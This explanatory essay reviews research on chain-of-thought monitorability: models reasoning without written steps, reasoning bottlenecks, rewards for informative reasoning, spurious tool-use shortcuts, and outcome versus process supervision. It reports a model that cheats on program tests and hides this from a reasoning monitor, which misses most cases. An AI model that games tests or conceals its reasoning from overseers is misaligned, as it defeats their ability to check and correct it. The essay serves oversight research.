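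Even text that a model needs to write to reach its answer may leave out what an overseer wants to know, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) suggests. The paper distinguishes between which steps a model took and why it gave an answer. For example, a model might have to write out a long calculation but never mention the hint that made it choose one method over another.

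Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that weaken oversight. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes are happening faster than AISI expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested without writing out any working and solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

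Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, appears to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining are better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Some changes to a network's architecture also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between prediction and unwritten reasoning. If that link holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will keep making written reasoning less of a bottleneck, even if nobody intends this.

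### Closing the direct route

One remedy is to hide the question when the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had a model read a question, write reasoning of limited length, and then answer from that reasoning alone. The written reasoning is a true bottleneck because everything the answer depends on has to pass through it.

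Training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across several sets of questions, accuracy averaged 3 to 4 percentage points below that of a version that could still use the question. Corrupting the text reduced the probability of the right answer more than it did for the unrestricted version, which is direct evidence that the answers relied on the text. Other models could use the text too, so it probably wasn't in a private code.

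However, the model still has access to the question while it writes. It could compute the answer internally and write down little more than the result, just as an encoder can compute an exclusive-or before the bottleneck. The final answer would depend entirely on the text, but the text wouldn't show which parts of the question mattered.

Developers also shorten written reasoning to reduce costs, which is similar to penalizing the model for each bit it uses. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested how this affects oversight. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how complete and understandable its reasoning was. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. A tighter limit on a readable channel can therefore make it less useful to a reader, because the shortest text that leads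 to the right answer may omit what the reader needs.

Their remedy is the opposite of a bottleneck. It rewards the model for reasoning that carries more information about its output. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, and the reward for a piece z followed by output o depends on

log p(o|x,z) − log [average of p(o|x,z_k) over all the pieces z_k].

Suppose there are four pieces, and the output has a probability of 80% after its own piece and 10% after each of the others. The average is 27.5%, so the difference is log₂(0.8/0.275), or about 1.5 bits. If the output were equally likely after all four, the difference would be zero. A further penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given text, so that it can't easily raise its reward by inventing a private code.

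This training recovered 56.3% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. But simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in this test.

The method had a clearer advantage with a smaller model that had learned to write programs that cheat on their tests and to hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor in the table reads only the reasoning.

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
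|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less. When it did cheat, the monitor still missed more than 60% of cases.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, had the model continue from each one, and looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On the science questions, only 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's original reasoning texts contained such a passage. The share was 37% after shortening and 41–42% after the remedy, but these differences are within the margin of error. The other texts may still have affected the answer through many smaller changes,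 but a monitor can't assume that the answer depended on any particular passage it reads.

### Searches that the question didn't call for

Language agents also choose actions, such as whether to search the web or run a program. The reasons for these choices may be hidden even though the choices themselves are visible. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually need Python. They added a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. During training, the cue and the type of question predicted the right tool equally well, and each took one bit to represent, so compression would not have removed the shortcut of relying on the cue.

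The researchers then gave the trained agent maths questions with and without the web-index label. The label raised the rate of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on school maths problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder ones. Accuracy on the harder problems was almost the same with the label (53.4%) as without it (54.0%), so an overseer who checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut.

Code-like cues had little effect when the researchers attached them to the maths questions instead. The agent's accuracy improved during training on factual questions but not on maths, so it may not have learned to use Python well enough to form a shortcut. Code-like cues on factual questions raised searches on maths questions by at most 3.5 points. The shortcut therefore seems to require both a tool the agent has learned to use and a cue whose meaning suits that tool.

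Yang and colleagues also varied how often one cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, went with search during training.

| Cue examples that went with search | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
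| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect largely disappeared below 80%, but each row comes from a single training run, and the threshold may differ for other cues or models.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers changed the reward. The agent received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Extra searches on maths questions fell to between 0 and 0.3 points for all three cues that resembled search. The agent could still use everything in the prompt, so this method isn't a bottleneck. A fixed penalty for every search would have been closer to a penalty on using information, but it would also have discouraged useful searches. The judge avoids this by supplying outside knowledge about which searches a question needs.

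The published results for this remedy cover only maths questions, where an agent that had stopped searching would look just as good. A test on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it should.

### Do rewards for the final answer favour shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues at first rewarded their agent only for its final answer. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a general theory of why such rewards lead to shortcuts. It compares outcome supervision, which rewards the final answer, with process supervision, which also checks each step of the reasoning.

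The theory makes two main assumptions. In training, once we know the shortcut S, the proper reasoning C adds nothing to a forecast of the reward. The shortcut is also much easier to learn. Chen and colleagues conclude that training will tend towards an internal code Z that depends only on S, so that

I(Z;C|S) = 0.

They describe this as a trade-off between information about the reward and compression of the input, and use the bottleneck objective to express it. But they call that objective a "conceptual surrogate" for the actual training loss, which has no penalty for information. Their proof relies instead on the assumption that shortcuts take fewer examples to learn, which is different from taking fewer bits to encode. The equation is true of any code computed from S alone, so the explanation depends on the assumption that training prefers such a code. The theory is a reasonable account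 of how shortcuts could arise, but it isn't evidence that language models have an information bottleneck.

Another result explains why more data may not help. If a model relies on a shortcut that works for 90% of problem types, and its average loss on the rest is at least 0.5, its overall loss is at least 0.05. To get below that, it needs examples where the shortcut fails, rather than more examples of the same kind.

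The experiments used 472 maths problems in their original form and with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14.

| Model | Supervision | Original rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
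| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar results under the original rules, but process supervision was much better when the rules changed. Models with outcome supervision often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the usual order. A monitor could have caught this mistake by checking the calculation, but not by looking only for the rule in the written reasoning.

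These results don't show that outcome rewards created the problem. The shortcut was ordinary arithmetic, which the models had learned in pretraining, and the study doesn't report how the models handled changed rules before training with either kind of supervision. Outcome rewards may have left an existing habit in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts outside such tests are often subtler, and that checking each step is expensive and may be impossible where people can't agree on the correct steps.
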